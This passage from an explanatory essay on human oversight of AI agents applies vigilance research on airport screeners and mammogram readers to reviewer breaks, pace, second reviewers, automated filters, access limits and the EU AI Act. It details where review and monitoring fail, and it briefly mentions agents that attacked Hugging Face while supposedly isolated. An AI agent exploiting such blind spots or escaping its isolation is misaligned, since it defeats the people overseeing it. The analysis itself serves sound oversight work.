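Screeners may also relax once they know that a bag contains no projected threat, so Buser and colleagues recommend keeping the tests with real items. A company's red team could similarly give an agent a harmful task occasionally, in an environment where the action can do no damage, and see whether the usual reviewers stop it.

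### Breaks, rotation and pace

European rules limit airport screeners to about 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the screen, according to the aviation security research centre CASRA (2018). Screeners at a checkpoint can spend those ten minutes on another job, such as searching bags, but this is harder to arrange when they work in a separate room. If reviewers of AI systems had no other job to rotate to, the same rule would leave 40 minutes of review in every hour, and their employer would need 50% more reviewers to cover the same work.

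The evidence for a limit this short is weak. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) followed 41 airport screeners for four months. Some worked in 20-minute sessions, while others could continue for up to an hour but averaged 35 minutes because they could stop when tired. In the longer sessions, the share of projected threats caught fell over time only when screeners were checking many images a minute. In the simulation study *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, detection did not decline over 60 minutes with or without breaks, but people who took breaks felt less distress.

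The largest study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) by Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, examined how 360 experts in England read screening mammograms from over a million women. The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. They detected cancers as reliably late in a session as early on, in runs of up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. As a session went on, they recalled fewer women for further tests (3.24% by the 200th case, compared with 4.66% at the start) and took about 55 seconds per case instead of 74.

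Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that experts should be free to choose how long they read. They explain the pattern mainly by experts becoming stricter about which women to recall. This did not detectably reduce the number of cancers found, they argue, because the experts recalled so many women to begin with. Reviewers who already report very little have less room to become stricter without missing real problems. In a Norwegian study that the researchers cite, recalls of healthy women fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but detected cancers also fell by 5%.

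How fast reviewers work may matter more than how long they work. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez in which screeners who checked more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of projected threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At lower speeds, performance held steady. This supports a limit on items per hour, but only indirectly, because nobody assigned the speeds and busy periods may differ in other ways. The 5.4 figure can't be applied to code or transcripts, but a company could find its own limit by comparing the share of seeded problems its reviewers catch in slow and busy hours.

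None of these studies tested protected review time, meaning hours in which reviewers have no other duties. The argument for it is based on the time-pressure experiments, and that argument doesn't hold if the quota still leaves reviewers too little time for each item.

### What a second reviewer adds

If each reviewer misses 40% of problems and their misses are independent, both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But some problems may be invisible to everyone, for example because a crucial line is missing from the log. If 20% of problems are invisible and each reviewer independently misses a quarter of the rest, each still misses 40% in total (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), but both now miss 25% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25²).

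| Reviewers | Problems all of them miss, if independent | Problems all of them miss, if 20% are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% |

In the last column, more reviewers of the same kind add very little after the second. Someone who can see what the others can't, such as a database specialist or a person with access to another log, would add more. An organisation can estimate how much reviewers' misses overlap by giving two people the same 100 seeded problems. If each misses 40 and about 16 of those are the same, their errors are close to independent, whereas 25 shared misses would mean they have blind spots in common.

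Laboratory results on pairs of searchers are mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which two people checking the same mammograms missed significantly fewer cancers than one. It also cites work by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type. However, when Wolfe and colleagues had two searchers work together, it was one of the remedies that failed. Perhaps each relied on the other, so it seems safer to have the second reviewer decide before seeing the first one's verdict.

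Second reviews also take reviewer time that could go to seeded cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding catch trials, a form of seeded case, did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

When reviewers are scarce, reading an output a second time can catch fewer problems than reading a new one. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 20 problems, a team has time for 1,000 readings, and reading everything once catches 12 of the problems. Reading a random half twice would catch at most about eight, because that half contains only about ten. Second readings make sense once everything has been read once, or for outputs that could do unusual harm.

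### Pairing a person with an automated check

The same arithmetic applies when the second reviewer is software. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI system can still make a laboratory safer if it notices hazards that people overlook. This is a fair objection to rejecting every system that scores below a fixed threshold, such as 70%. A table in the paper then estimates the benefit:

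| | Hazards the person misses | Hazards the AI misses | Hazards both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Tired person, average AI | 50% | 30% | 15% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the other two, which is correct only if the misses are independent. The paper calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, but it assumes, without measuring it, that an advisory system's errors are largely uncorrelated with people's lapses. With miss rates of 20% and 30%, the share of hazards that both miss could be anything from zero to 20%. If 10% of hazards can't be caught by either and the remaining misses are independent, that share is about 12%, twice the 6% in the table.

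The table also assumes that people search just as carefully with the AI as without it. In the experiment with reliable marks on a screen, people found far fewer of the unmarked targets. If a person overlooks 40% rather than 20% of the hazards that the AI doesn't flag, the pair again misses 12%. Someone also has to act on every warning, which may be too much to expect of the tired person in the table's last row.

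Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a fall of 45%. The multiplication in the table's middle row gives a fall of 70%. The tasks differ, but the measured fall is a better guide than the calculated one.

In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, 110 were approved by both the testers and the classifier, compared with about 100 expected if their errors had been independent.

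### Sending people fewer and riskier decisions

An organisation can also reserve reviewers' attention for actions that could do serious harm. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB proposes that banks consider the effect on customers, the value at risk, whether the action can be reversed, and uncertainty. A large transfer to a new recipient may need a person's judgement, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not. Pan cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight accounted for 70–75% of the variable running costs of one banking agent. The article is an opinion piece, and Pan's company sells software to such banks. Pan does not test the four factors, but says the industry needs evidence on where human intervention catches real problems.

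Reversibility can be hard to judge. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied, and that in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. These counts are rough because an AI model judged the runs from their records. Restoring an agent also leaves its effects on other systems in place, such as an account that one agent renamed, and some restored agents repeat payments they have already made. A routing rule should therefore depend on whether someone can undo an action's effects in the outside world, and on who would notice the need in time.

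Small actions can also add up. Deleting one duplicate customer record is easy to reverse and hardly worth reviewing, but 10,000 deletions by an agent are worth a reviewer's time. A rule that considers each action separately would never send them to a reviewer.

Limiting what an agent can access leaves reviewers with fewer decisions. Suppose an agent that corrects date formats makes 100 requests an hour. Seventy are to read or edit files in a disposable copy of the project, and 20 are to connect to a live server that it doesn't need. If the company lets the agent work freely in the copy and blocks its access to the server, ten requests remain, and a reviewer has up to six minutes for each. The block also protects the server when the reviewer's attention lapses. But these benefits depend on the restrictions working, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be working in isolation.

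### What a filter hides

Like an AI critic, a filter changes how rare problems are in what people review, but it can also keep some items from them altogether. Imagine 10,000 actions, of which 100 are problems. A filter flags 80 of the problems and 5% of the sound actions, or 495. The reviewer has a d′ of 2, judges independently of the filter and wants to make as few errors as possible:

| What the person reviews | Actions | Share with a problem | Problems the person catches |
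|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 1% | 10 of 100 |
| Only what the filter flags | 575 | 14% | 43 of 80 |
| Only what the filter passes | 9,425 | 0.2% | Fewer than 1 of 20 |

People who see only the flagged actions catch four times as many problems and read far less. But they also overrule the filter on 37 real problems, which is a reason to tell them how much harm a miss would do. In the last row, the filter blocks what it flags and people check the rest. This stops about 80 problems, almost all of them caught by the filter, but it also wrongly blocks 495 actions.

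Nobody in the second row sees the 20 problems that the filter passed. Based on its records, the company would calculate that reviewers catch 43 of 80 problems, or 54%, when the whole process catches only 43%. A random sample of 500 passed actions would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 20. Seeding problems before the filter is more informative, because it tests the filter and the reviewers together and shows which of them let each missed problem through.

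### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system or decide not to use it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

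These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent falls into neither group, so most of the approval requests that developers answer would remain outside Article 14.

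Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or explicitly require anyone to measure the catch rate. Providers have to assess which oversight measures a system needs and record this in its technical documentation. A regulator might argue that nobody can call oversight effective without evidence that it works, but a provider could cite a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias.

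The article is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person would accept 40% of false matches and their errors were independent, 16% would get past both. The real share is probably higher, because both people look at the same two photographs and a stranger who closely resembles the suspect is likely to fool them both.
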